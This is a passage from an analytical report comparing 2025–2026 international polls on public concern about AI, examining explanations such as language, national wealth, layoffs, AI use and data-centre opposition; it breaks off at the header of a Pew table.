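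Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes worldwide have changed little since the jump that followed ChatGPT. Britain may be an exception. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts nervousness there at 62 per cent, up a point from 2025, and excitement at 29 per cent, down from 37. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 8-point fall. In September 2026, Ipsos (2026) reported growing anxiety in Britain about technology in general, and YouGov reported rising worry about AI. The gap between Britain and the continent may therefore have begun to widen in 2026, but only if worry rose more slowly on the continent.

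### The Atlantic or the English language

On nervousness about AI, Britons and the Irish answer like North Americans rather than like the French and Germans, so the Atlantic is not the dividing line. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of Americans and Canadians were nervous, and Britain and Ireland averaged 62.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in the seven continental countries. Australia was at 67 per cent. In the 2024 survey, New Zealand was at 66 per cent, second only to Ireland among the 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *NZers Are More Informed On AI But Remain Nervous* (2024).

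North Americans do not consistently stand apart in their pessimism about AI and jobs. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that 67 per cent of Americans and 68 per cent of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, which put them at the pessimistic end of the countries surveyed. That result supports a divide between North America and Europe, but in YouGov's poll Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect job losses.

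English describes the dividing line better, but that does not mean the language itself makes people nervous. English is also an official language in Singapore, where 58 per cent were nervous but 67 per cent were excited, and in South Africa, where the figures were 47 and 61. Nervousness also varied among the Spanish-speaking countries in the Ipsos survey, from 46 per cent in Argentina to 60 per cent in Chile. The five Western countries that Ipsos calls the "Anglosphere" share other things besides English, including wealth and a good deal of news and entertainment, and any of these could matter.

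As in the Mandate survey, translation may explain part of the division, particularly on the word "nervous". It is unlikely to explain all of it, because YouGov found the same division when it asked about drawbacks and about worry over future careers. For translation alone to produce this pattern, the translations of all these words would have to be skewed in the same direction in five countries.

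Ireland fits the English-speaking pattern on nervousness even though it belongs to the European Union and applies the same AI legislation as France and Germany, so EU membership by itself evidently doesn't make people less nervous. Irish answers to the other Ipsos questions are closer to those in continental Europe. In 2025, 41 per cent were excited, about the same as in France, and 48 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks, the same as in Hungary.

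Australia and Canada fit the English-speaking pattern on worry but only partly on harm. Australians gave AI a net score of −10 for its effect on society, which was less negative than the French score. Canadians were the least excited of the 30 publics that Ipsos surveyed in 2025 and the least likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, yet YouGov found them almost evenly split on whether AI had been good or bad for society. That question is the closest to Mandate's, and on it Canada is similar to Poland and the Netherlands, while the United States and Britain differ from the rest.

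## Pew's surveys: concern and job fears in rich countries

YouGov and Ipsos survey people online. Pew Research Center interviews random samples, in most countries by telephone or in person, so its international surveys are a useful check on theirs. Like the other pollsters, Pew finds Americans unusually worried about AI. But on Pew's question, concern in Britain is within the range of the continental countries, and Italians and Greeks are about as worried as Americans.

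### Concern in 25 countries

For its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, an average of about 1,180 per country. It telephoned people in all ten European countries and in Canada, Japan and South Korea. It used a random-sample panel in Australia and interviewed people face to face in the other ten countries. The American figures come from 5,023 members of Pew's own panel, who answered in June.

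Pew asked its usual question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy (50 per cent), Australia (49), Brazil (48) and Greece (47), and lowest in South Korea (16). Israel had the largest share who were mainly excited, at 29 per cent.

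The table below covers the English-speaking and European countries. The last column excludes people who were equally concerned and excited or gave no answer, and gives the percentage of the rest who were mainly concerned.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 83 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 79 |
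| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 83 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 75 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 81 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 82 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 67 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 71 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 65 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 58 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 63 |
| Average of the nine continental countries | 37 | 44 | 16 | 70 |

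Americans were 13 points above the continental average, close to the 15-point gap in the Mandate survey. The six continental countries that Dessewffy names also average 37 per cent, so the choice of countries makes little difference to that comparison.

Britons were 11 points above the continent and 4 below the Americans in the Mandate survey, but 2 above and 11 below in Pew's. With about 1,180 interviews in Britain, sampling error could easily produce a gap of 2 points but not one of 11. On Pew's question, Britons are hard to tell apart from continental Europeans, and the share of concerned answers was the same in Britain as in Spain.

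Dessewffy's article left open whether continental Europeans seem less negative only because more of them avoid taking a side. Pew's figures suggest that this explains a small part of the difference. The middle answer was 6 points more common on the continent than in the United States, but among people who took a side, 83 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with an average of 70 per cent on the continent.

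The European countries also span a range of 21 points, from Germany to Italy, which is wider than the gap between the continental average and the United States. The seven countries other than Italy and Greece average 34 per cent.

Italy's result is the hardest to reconcile with the other polls. In the Ipsos survey of the same year, Italians were among the least nervous Europeans, slightly less nervous than Germans, and YouGov found that more Italians expected benefits from AI than drawbacks. In Pew's survey, however, the share who were concerned was 21 points higher in Italy than in Germany. Pew's telephone sample presumably included more people who are seldom online, and Pew found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. This could make Pew's respondents more worried than an online panel, but the difference in sampling should have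 had some effect in Germany too.

The difference in interviewing methods might exaggerate the American figure. People tend to favour answers near the top of a list they read on a screen, and the last answer in a list they hear. The questionnaire for Pew's June 2026 American poll always lists "equally concerned and excited" last (Pew Research Center, 2026). If Pew used the same order on the telephone, Europeans may have chosen the middle answer more often for that reason alone. The effect can't have been very large, since Italians, Greeks and Spaniards, all interviewed by telephone, chose the middle answer about as rarely as Americans did.

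### The American trend since 2021

Pew has put the question to Americans every year since 2021, although it worded it differently the first time. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series, in percentages:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
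| Equally both | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 polls, when the concerned share grew by 14 points while the middle group fell by 10 and the excited group by 5. Since then the concerned share has changed by no more than 2 points a year. The 2026 poll of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance could explain all the movement since 2023.

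The jump coincided with the spread of ChatGPT and with the rise in nervousness that Ipsos recorded in both language groups. A narrow majority of Americans, or close to it, have therefore been worried for three years, and there is little evidence in this series that they have recently turned against AI.

Although the total was stable, concern kept rising among adults under 30 after 2024 and fell from 56 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64.

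### Jobs and inequality in the 2026 survey

In September 2026 Pew published *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers 37 countries. It reports a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general, but pessimism about its likely effects on jobs and economic inequality. The results probably come from an international survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between 8 February and 13 May (Pew Research Center, 2026). The United States, which Pew surveys separately, would be the 37th.

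That survey included all ten European countries from 2025 and added twelve countries or territories, most of them middle-income, such as Bangladesh, Ghana and Peru. A median of 37 per cent were mainly concerned about AI and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The median for concern was 3 points higher than in 2025, but the two medians do not show a trend because the list of countries changed.

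Lippert found that concern grew in only some places. One was Hungary, as Horváth (2026) reported in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article for the news site 444. In 2025, Hungarians were 17 points less concerned than Americans. American concern then rose by only 2 points, so Hungary may have narrowed the gap.

Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. A median of 46 per cent expected fewer jobs, 9 per cent more and 13 per cent little difference, while 25 per cent were not sure. In the United States, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, 5 per cent more and 10 per cent little difference, while 14 per cent were not sure. TechSpot reports that only South Koreans and Australians were more pessimistic, both at 76 per cent. In Hungary, about half expected fewer jobs, close to the median and some 20 points below the American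 figure.

Only those two countries ranked above the United States, so none of the ten European publics, including Britain's, was more pessimistic about jobs than Americans. Mandate found a gap in the same direction between Americans and continental Europeans. Pew's result fits less well with YouGov's finding that Britons, along with Australians, were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Pew asked about a period of 20 years and YouGov did not, which might matter because someone who expects a decade of job losses followed by new kinds of work could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

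TechSpot reports that more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, and that this view was also more common in richer countries.

### Whether richer countries worry more

Lippert concludes that concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries. If national wealth makes people worry, Americans would be the most worried because they are the richest. The gap Dessewffy describes might then have little to do with which side of the Atlantic people live on or whether they speak English.

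Such a link is plausible because rich countries have more office workers, whose tasks current AI systems can do best. TechSpot suggests that fear for white-collar jobs lies behind the pattern. People in rich countries have also heard more about AI. In its 2025 survey, Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between gross domestic product (GDP) per person and the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. In the United States, where GDP per person is about $86,000, 47 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12 per cent in Kenya, where GDP per person is about $2,200.

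Pessimism about jobs seems to rise with income. The three most pessimistic countries in 2026 were all rich, while in Nigeria 26 per cent expected fewer jobs and 27 per cent expected more. In Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was the most common answer.

Some of that link reflects differences in who has an opinion. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. The same is probably true between countries. The share expecting fewer jobs was 25 points higher in the United States than at the median. Leaving out people who were unsure, it was 83 per cent in the United States and about 68 per cent at the median (approximate because it combines two medians), a gap of 15 points. Wealth is therefore associated both with having a view about AI and jobs and with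 that view being pessimistic.

National income is much less closely linked to general concern. In the 2025 survey, an average of 36 per cent were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries and 32 per cent in the nine middle-income countries. The rich countries differed far more from one another, ranging from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy. Using World Bank figures for GDP per person in 2024, the correlation between income and concern across all 25 countries is roughly 0.3. It falls to about 0.2 without the United States, which is the richest country and one of the two most concerned.

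Several countries do not fit the explanation well. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, though their incomes are much lower. The Japanese, at 28 per cent, and the Israelis, at 21 per cent, were less concerned than people in Indonesia or Kenya.

Within Europe the relationship is reversed, with less concern in the richest countries than in the poorest. Concern averaged 31 per cent in the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany, which have the highest GDP per person of the ten European countries, and 39 per cent in Greece, Poland and Hungary, which have the lowest. Three countries at each end are too few to show that wealth reduces concern, and Greece accounts for most of the difference. But if wealth explained concern, Germans and Swedes would be among the most worried people in Europe, and they were the least worried.

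Awareness of AI doesn't explain the European pattern either. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 52 per cent in France and 51 per cent in Germany, slightly higher than in the United States, yet both publics were far less concerned than Americans. Only 34 per cent of Greeks had heard a lot, yet nearly half of Greeks were mainly concerned. This counts against Dessewffy's picture of well-informed English-speaking publics that have made up their minds while the continent is still forming a view. In Canada and Britain, 41 per cent had heard a lot about AI, a smaller share than in France, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands or Italy.

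The division between high-income and middle-income countries does not help explain the differences between countries in the Mandate survey, because every country that Dessewffy names is high-income. Differences in wealth among high-income countries could explain why Americans see more harm than Hungarians do, but they could hardly explain why Britons see more than the continent as a whole, since Britain is no richer per person than Germany.

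### Layoffs and the fear of them

Dessewffy's own explanation is more specific: layoffs attributed to AI have reached the United States but not yet Europe.

The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals about one in 770 of the country's roughly 160 million jobs.

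Few Americans can have learned about these layoffs first-hand. If each person who lost a job told 20 other adults, with no overlap, about 4 million adults would know someone affected. That is less than 2 per cent of the adult population, far too few to produce Mandate's gap.

Goldman's total depends on what companies say about themselves. It would be too low if firms cut jobs because of AI without saying so, or if they stopped hiring instead. It would be too high if executives blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, perhaps because AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. Even if the true number were five times as large, it would still be less than 1 per cent of American jobs.

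Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports research indicating that people lose their jobs to AI far less often than the public believes. It adds that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff may partly explain the weak hiring of young white-collar workers. If so, some Americans may be blaming AI for problems with other causes.

A proper test of Dessewffy's explanation would compare Goldman's count with a European count made in the same way. The European Union has about 200 million workers, so layoffs at the American rate would total about 260,000 over the same period. For his explanation to hold, the European total must be well below that. It may be, especially since EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, which can delay them. But if the American rate is too low for many people to have noticed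 the layoffs directly, personal experience would not explain much of the gap, even if the European rate is lower still.

In Europe, evidence that people fear losing jobs to AI is easier to find than evidence of actual losses. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, writes that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers that Pew found among young Americans. Half of Hungarians expect AI to eliminate jobs, even though Dessewffy counts Hungary among the countries the layoffs have not reached.

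The timing also fits his explanation poorly. American concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 polls, and Goldman's count begins in May 2023. The layoffs then accumulated for three years while the share of Americans who were mainly concerned stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. If layoffs were driving public concern, it should have kept rising.

Expectations about jobs did change as Dessewffy's argument implies. The share of Americans who foresaw fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026, too large a rise to be chance in samples of this size. Pew had previously asked the question only in the United States, so these surveys cannot show whether pessimism about jobs rose faster there than in Europe. General concern rose by only one point over the same two years.

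South Koreans show most clearly that people can expect AI to take many jobs and still be excited about it. They were tied for the most pessimistic about jobs in 2026, but a year earlier only 16 per cent were mainly concerned about AI, and 61 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

Layoffs could still have affected the opinion that Mandate measured. Pew asked how AI makes people feel, while Mandate asked about harm already done, and someone might cite layoffs as evidence of that harm. Any such effect would have to come mainly through the news. Axios considers alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses a clear influence on the public mood, and those can reach far more people than the layoffs themselves. Americans presumably see the most of them, and people in other English-speaking countries can read the same stories without translation. That could help explain why Australians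 tie for the most pessimistic about jobs, but not why South Koreans tie with them.

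## Gallup's survey: AI use, trust and worry

Gallup's new international survey set out to record mixed feelings like those of the South Koreans, who expect AI to take jobs though few are mainly worried about it. Gallup, working with Microsoft, also asked people how often they use AI and whether they trust its answers, so the results can test Dessewffy's belief that Britons and Americans use chatbots less because they are sceptical of them. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported the first results in September, for 37 of the more than 140 countries Gallup plans to cover.

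### What Gallup asked

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The questions are part of its World Poll, for which it normally interviews random samples by telephone or face to face. The first results cover 37 countries, not including India or Australia. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, had not yet seen results from Germany or France when he spoke to Matthew Gault for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026).

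The survey measures whether people have heard of AI, how often they use it, whether they trust it to give accurate information, what effect they expect it to have, and how it makes them feel. Interviewers define AI by naming common uses, such as writing text or creating images, and tools familiar in the respondent's country. Lau and Nugroho report that a more abstract definition, close to the one Ipsos used in its first AI Monitor, confused people when Gallup tested it. Gallup's respondents were therefore probably thinking of chatbots, while some of Ipsos's may have been thinking of robots.

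People who have never heard of AI skip the remaining questions. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, says that 96 per cent of adults in Singapore have heard of AI, but only 12 per cent in Malawi. Skipping therefore hardly affects Singapore's results, but Malawi's results on trust and emotion describe only about 120 people, who are probably better educated than most Malawians, and have a margin of error of up to 9 points.

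Gallup counts employed people as daily users if they use AI every day for work or personal reasons, and people without a job if they use it every day. Someone who uses a chatbot every day only because her employer requires it therefore counts as a daily user, which probably raises the figures for countries with many office jobs.

### Who is worried

In 34 of the 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. A median of 72 per cent of people reported at least one positive emotion, and a median of 41 per cent reported at least one negative emotion. However, Gallup seems to have counted curiosity, the most common answer, as a positive emotion, and people can be curious about something they dislike.

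People's expectations of AI were less favourable than their feelings about it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries most people who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but only 18 countries had a majority who expected it to be good for their country. In Singapore, 77 per cent thought it would help the country, compared with 36 per cent in the United States.

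The table shows the seven countries where worry was highest, alongside earlier results from Ipsos and Pew. All figures are percentages, and a dash means there is no figure for that year.

| Country | Worried (Gallup, 2026) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2025) | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74 | 64 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 67 | 52 | 34 |
| Canada | 64 | 64 | 45 |
| Britain | 63 | 61 | 39 |
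| New Zealand | 61 | – | – |
| Ireland | 60 | 64 | – |
| Malta | 57 | – | – |

With 1,000 people surveyed in each country, a difference of about 4 points could be due to chance. Americans were clearly the most worried, but the differences among Canadians, Britons, New Zealanders and the Irish are too small to rank them reliably. Britons were 11 points less worried than Americans, the same gap as in Pew's survey.

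English is the main language in five of the seven countries and an official one in Malta. The Dutch result is surprising because in the other two surveys the Dutch were less worried than Britons, and in Pew's they were slightly less concerned than the average for the continent.

The form of the question may explain this. Because Gallup asked about each emotion separately, someone who was both worried and hopeful counted as worried. Pew put many such people in its middle group, "equally concerned and excited", which contained 48 per cent of the Dutch and 38 per cent of Americans. Adding that group to the mainly concerned gives 82 per cent for the Netherlands and 88 per cent for the United States. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 6, close to the 7 Gallup found. By the same count, Germany is at 82 per cent and France at 84, so Gallup may well find Germans and French people about as worried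 as the Dutch.

Worry about AI is not limited to the West, although Diego-Rosell told Gault that it "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Pew found Brazilians almost as concerned as Americans in 2025. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) examined concern about using technology for job replacement, driverless cars and robotic surgery in a 2024 survey of 29 countries. People in the Philippines were the most concerned about all three.

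### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

In the seven worried countries, an average of 29 per cent of people use AI every day, compared with 17 per cent in the other 30. Yet within countries, daily users tend to be less worried than other people. Gallup calls this combination the "Paradox of the Worried West". Antipov gives the figures by frequency of use for two of the countries. The last column is the percentage who trust AI's accuracy completely or to a large extent.

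| Use of AI | Worried, United States | Worried, Canada | Trust its accuracy, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 68 | 54 | 45 |
| Less often | 80 | 72 | 26 if weekly, 15 if less than weekly |
| Never | 74 | 69 | 8 |

A pattern among individuals can reverse when one compares countries. Suppose two countries have 1,000 adults each:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 400 | 100 |
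| Worried daily users | 240 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Other adults | 600 | 900 |
| Worried other adults | 480 (80%) | 360 (40%) |
| All worried adults | 720 (72%) | 380 (38%) |

In both countries, daily users are 20 points less likely to be worried than everyone else. Country A has four times as many daily users as country B, but its share of worried people is 34 points higher because something other than use makes both groups in A more worried. Daily use may even be lowering A's total. If A had only 100 daily users and the rates within each group stayed the same, 78 per cent of its people would be worried instead of 72.

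In both countries, the people who use AI most worry least. Someone who saw only the two national totals might instead conclude that using AI makes people worry. Statisticians call inferring how individuals behave from group averages the ecological fallacy.

The real figures for the United States and Canada follow the same pattern. Americans were more worried than Canadians at every level of use, by 14 points among daily users, 8 among less frequent users and 5 among people who had never used AI. Different levels of AI use therefore cannot explain why Americans are more worried. Even if every American were only as worried as the daily users, the national figure would be 68 per cent, still the highest of the 37 countries.

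In some countries, people use AI heavily and are optimistic about it. Singapore has the highest share of daily users in the survey, at 46 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of Singaporeans who know of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. In China, where 35 per cent use it daily, most people expect it to be good for the country. The paradox of heavy use alongside worry applies to one group of rich countries, which differ from the rest in many ways besides how much they use AI.

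### Whether low chatbot use means scepticism

Dessewffy's argument relies on Mandate's weekly figures for Britain, the United States and Spain, but even these only partly fit it. Americans use chatbots more than Britons do but were no less likely to say AI is doing harm.

Other measures of use give different levels, partly because they count different things:

| Source and measure | United States | Britain | Spain |
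|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate: chatbots, weekly, 2026 | 47 | 37 | 65 |
| YouGov: AI for personal tasks, weekly, 2025 | 37 | 23 | 41 |
| NORC: AI for personal tasks, weekly or more, November 2025 | 37 | – | – |
| Tech Newsday: chatbots, any use | 49 | – | – |
| Microsoft: AI, any use | – | about 35 | – |

The NORC figure of 37 per cent combines the 21 per cent of Americans who used AI daily with the 16 per cent who used it weekly. It comes from a poll of 1,090 adults in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The combined figure was 26 per cent in April 2025, seven months earlier. When use grows this fast, two polls taken half a year apart can differ widely and both be right. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which estimates use from web traffic rather than surveys, also shows rapid growth, from an average of 18 per cent of the population across the countries it covers in January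 2025 to 28 per cent a year later.

Growth could therefore account for much of the difference between Mandate's American figure and the older ones. That explanation fits less well with Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, which reports that 49 per cent of Americans surveyed used chatbots at all, and about a quarter of those users did so daily. Mandate's 47 per cent would agree with that only if nearly every American who used a chatbot did so every week. More likely, Mandate's respondents used chatbots more than the general public, as one would expect of people recruited online. If online recruits in Spain were even less typical of their country, sampling would explain some of Mandate's 18-point gap between Spaniards and Americans. YouGov's surveys found a gap of 4 points.

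Denmark is a clear counterexample to Dessewffy's argument. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* cites Microsoft estimates that AI use there is under 30 per cent, lower than in Britain. But in YouGov's 2025 poll, Danes were among the publics most favourable to AI, and much more favourable than Britons. The Netherlands also fits his argument poorly, but in the opposite direction. YouGov found slightly higher weekly use there than in Spain, yet Gallup found the Dutch more worried than any other public except Americans.

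Gallup's results within countries also count against his view. If people avoided AI mainly because they thought it harmful, those who had never used it should be the most worried. In both the United States and Canada, the most worried were those who used it sometimes. The American gap between them and people who had never used it is only 6 points, which could be chance if each group contained about 300 people. The results therefore don't establish that non-users are less worried, but they give no sign that non-users are more worried.

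Only 8 per cent of Americans who had never used AI placed much trust in its information, compared with 45 per cent of daily users. Some people may well avoid chatbots because they expect wrong answers. That would support a narrower version of Dessewffy's argument, that people doubt the technology works well enough to be worth using. It would not show that they think AI is bad for society, which is the opinion his headline figures measure.

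### Which way the cause runs

Diego-Rosell told Gault that the direction of causation was the survey's biggest unanswered question. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Both could be true, since a person who trusts a chatbot a little may try it, find it helpful and come to trust it more.

Use and comfort may also share a cause. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, men and highly educated people were more likely to be excited about AI, while women and older people were more concerned. If young male graduates use AI more for other reasons, such as their jobs, daily users would be less worried on average even if using AI didn't change how anyone felt. Comparing users and non-users of the same age, sex and education would remove much of this effect.

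Use could also increase worry. People who find AI accurate have less reason to fear its mistakes but more reason to fear for their jobs, as a translator might after watching a chatbot do a day's work in a minute. This would help explain why occasional users are the most worried group. It would also explain why trust is 37 points higher among Americans who use AI daily than among those who never use it, while worry is only 6 points lower.

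National trends are too imprecise to test whether using AI more often reduces worry, even though use has grown fast. NORC found that daily personal use in the United States rose by 7 points between April and November 2025. Suppose that becoming a daily user lowered a person's chance of being worried from 80 to 68 per cent. National worry would then fall by 7 per cent of 12 points, or less than one point, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

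The trends show that other influences can outweigh any calming effect of using AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that use and trust rose together in Japan, where ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users within a year. Over the same period, Americans became less favorable toward AI even as they found more reasons to use it. Gallup also recorded less favorable American attitudes in 2026.

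Interviewing the same people several times would give better evidence. A fall in worry after people began using AI daily would suggest that experience reduced it, while lower worry before they began would suggest that less worried people are more likely to become daily users. An experiment could give a firmer answer. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access and training, then compare the two halves' worries some months later.

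### A country's general mood

None of these explanations accounts for why Americans are more worried than Canadians who use AI equally often. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that the answers partly reflect how people in a country feel more generally, and that people who already feel a lot of worry or stress may react to AI in the same way. He was referring to the three countries where negative feelings prevailed, two of which, Egypt and Palestine, have little in common with the United States as places to encounter AI. He added that Gallup's data could not separate reactions to AI from people's wider circumstances.

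Israel fits this poorly, because it too has been at war. Yet Begeek reports that most Israelis who know of AI expect it to be good for their country, and Israel is one of only four countries where more than half of respondents strongly trust AI's accuracy. The Dutch are a second difficulty, since they regularly rank among the happiest nations in the World Happiness Report. But that ranking is based on how people rate their lives as a whole, and people can be satisfied with their lives and still worry a lot.

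Gallup could test this idea because its World Poll has for years asked people whether they felt worry, stress, sadness or anger during much of the previous day. Analysts could compare Americans who had not felt worried the day before with Canadians or Dutch people who had not. General mood would be a good explanation for the American lead in worry about AI if the lead disappeared in that comparison, but not if it stayed at 7 or 10 points. Analysts could also look at changes over time. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. If mood were responsible, anger in general should have risen too.

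Bautista and colleagues found that Americans were more concerned than the international average about job losses and driverless cars, but close to the average on robotic surgery. If a gloomy national mood explained the concern, it should extend to most uses of AI. They also calculated that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes, so national mood, or any other influence on a whole country, could explain no more than that. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, that much variation would still typically put a country 11 to 13 points above or below the average, so national mood could in principle produce a gap nearly as large as the one in the Mandate survey.

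## Public First's survey: AI's effect on society and data centres

In a survey published in June 2026, the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse, and whether they wanted more data centres built. The countries included the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and emerging economies such as India and Nigeria (GZERO Media, 2026). The results are a check on the size of the gap in the Mandate survey and on Dessewffy's suggestion that data centres help explain it. Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group backed by the AI company Anthropic.

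### AI's effect on society

Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most positive. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that 31 per cent of Americans expected AI to make society better and 40 per cent expected it to make society worse. That gives a net score of −9, with 29 per cent taking neither side.

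GZERO Media ranks the countries without giving their scores. If the French, British and German scores were also below zero, as its description implies, the ranking means all three were within 9 points of the American one. Mandate's figures suggest a larger gap. If 29 per cent of Americans took neither side in its survey too, their net score was −29, 15 points below the estimated −14 for the continent.

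Public First's survey therefore shows a difference in the same direction as Mandate's, but probably not of the same size. The comparison is rough because Public First asked what AI would do to society, while Mandate asked about harm already done, and because France and Germany are only two of Mandate's seven continental countries. Poles were less negative than Germans in Public First's survey, so including them would widen the gap.

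The two surveys also differ on Britain. Mandate found Britons close to Americans, but Public First found them between the French and the Germans, with Canadians closest to the Americans. That order fits a divide between North America and Europe better than a divide by language. YouGov found nearly the reverse when it asked about AI's effect on society, with Britons as negative as Americans and Canadians almost evenly split. Some of this may be chance. If Public First interviewed about 1,200 people in each country, the margin of error on the difference between two net scores would be nearly 7 points, too wide to rank the three European countries reliably.

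Americans' net score for AI's effect on society was +5 in 2024 and +4 in 2025, then fell 13 points to −9 in 2026. The net score for AI's effect on their own lives fell from +15 to +5 between 2024 and 2026. Pew's question about concern and excitement showed almost no change over this period. Both results could be right, since people who were already worried in 2024 may only later have concluded that AI would make society worse. In that case, some of the gap Mandate found in 2026 could be new, unless Europeans changed their minds just as fast.

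### American opposition to data centres

In August 2026 Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centres built, asked 2,007 American adults about ten kinds of local development. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community and 26 per cent would support one. Only 23 per cent would oppose a warehouse, which is also large and mostly windowless. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49 per cent would rather leave it empty than put a data centre on it.

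Other pollsters have found very different levels of local opposition to data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 71 per cent in March 2026, above the 53 per cent who opposed a local nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported 49 per cent in a survey from February and March. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reported that Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found 34 per cent in May.

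| Survey, 2026 | Oppose | Support | Neither, or no answer | Opposed, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71 | 27 | 2 | 72 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49 | 21 | 30 | 70 |
| Milltown Partners, May | 34 | 38 | 28 | 47 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81 |
| Public First and ITIF, August | 46 | 26 | 28 | 64 |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time, and their results differed by 22 points. Almost all of that difference arises because Annenberg offered a middle answer and Gallup did not. Among people who took a side, the two results are within 2 points of each other.

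Milltown's and Public First's results are lower even among people who took a side, so the middle answer does not explain them. Both firms surveyed people online, and Milltown says it recruited from online panels, whose members may be friendlier to technology. Milltown also interviewed only registered voters, with extra respondents in five states with data-centre projects.

Opposition to data centres rose sharply during 2026. Annenberg recorded a 12-point increase in about four months. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* describes a larger increase in polls by Heatmap Pro, from 42 to 71 per cent in nine months.

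Pew asked large random samples about particular effects. Its January survey appears in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) and its summer survey in Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*. The figures are the percentages who said data centres were mostly bad for each thing:

| Effect on | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise in points |
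|---|---|---|---|
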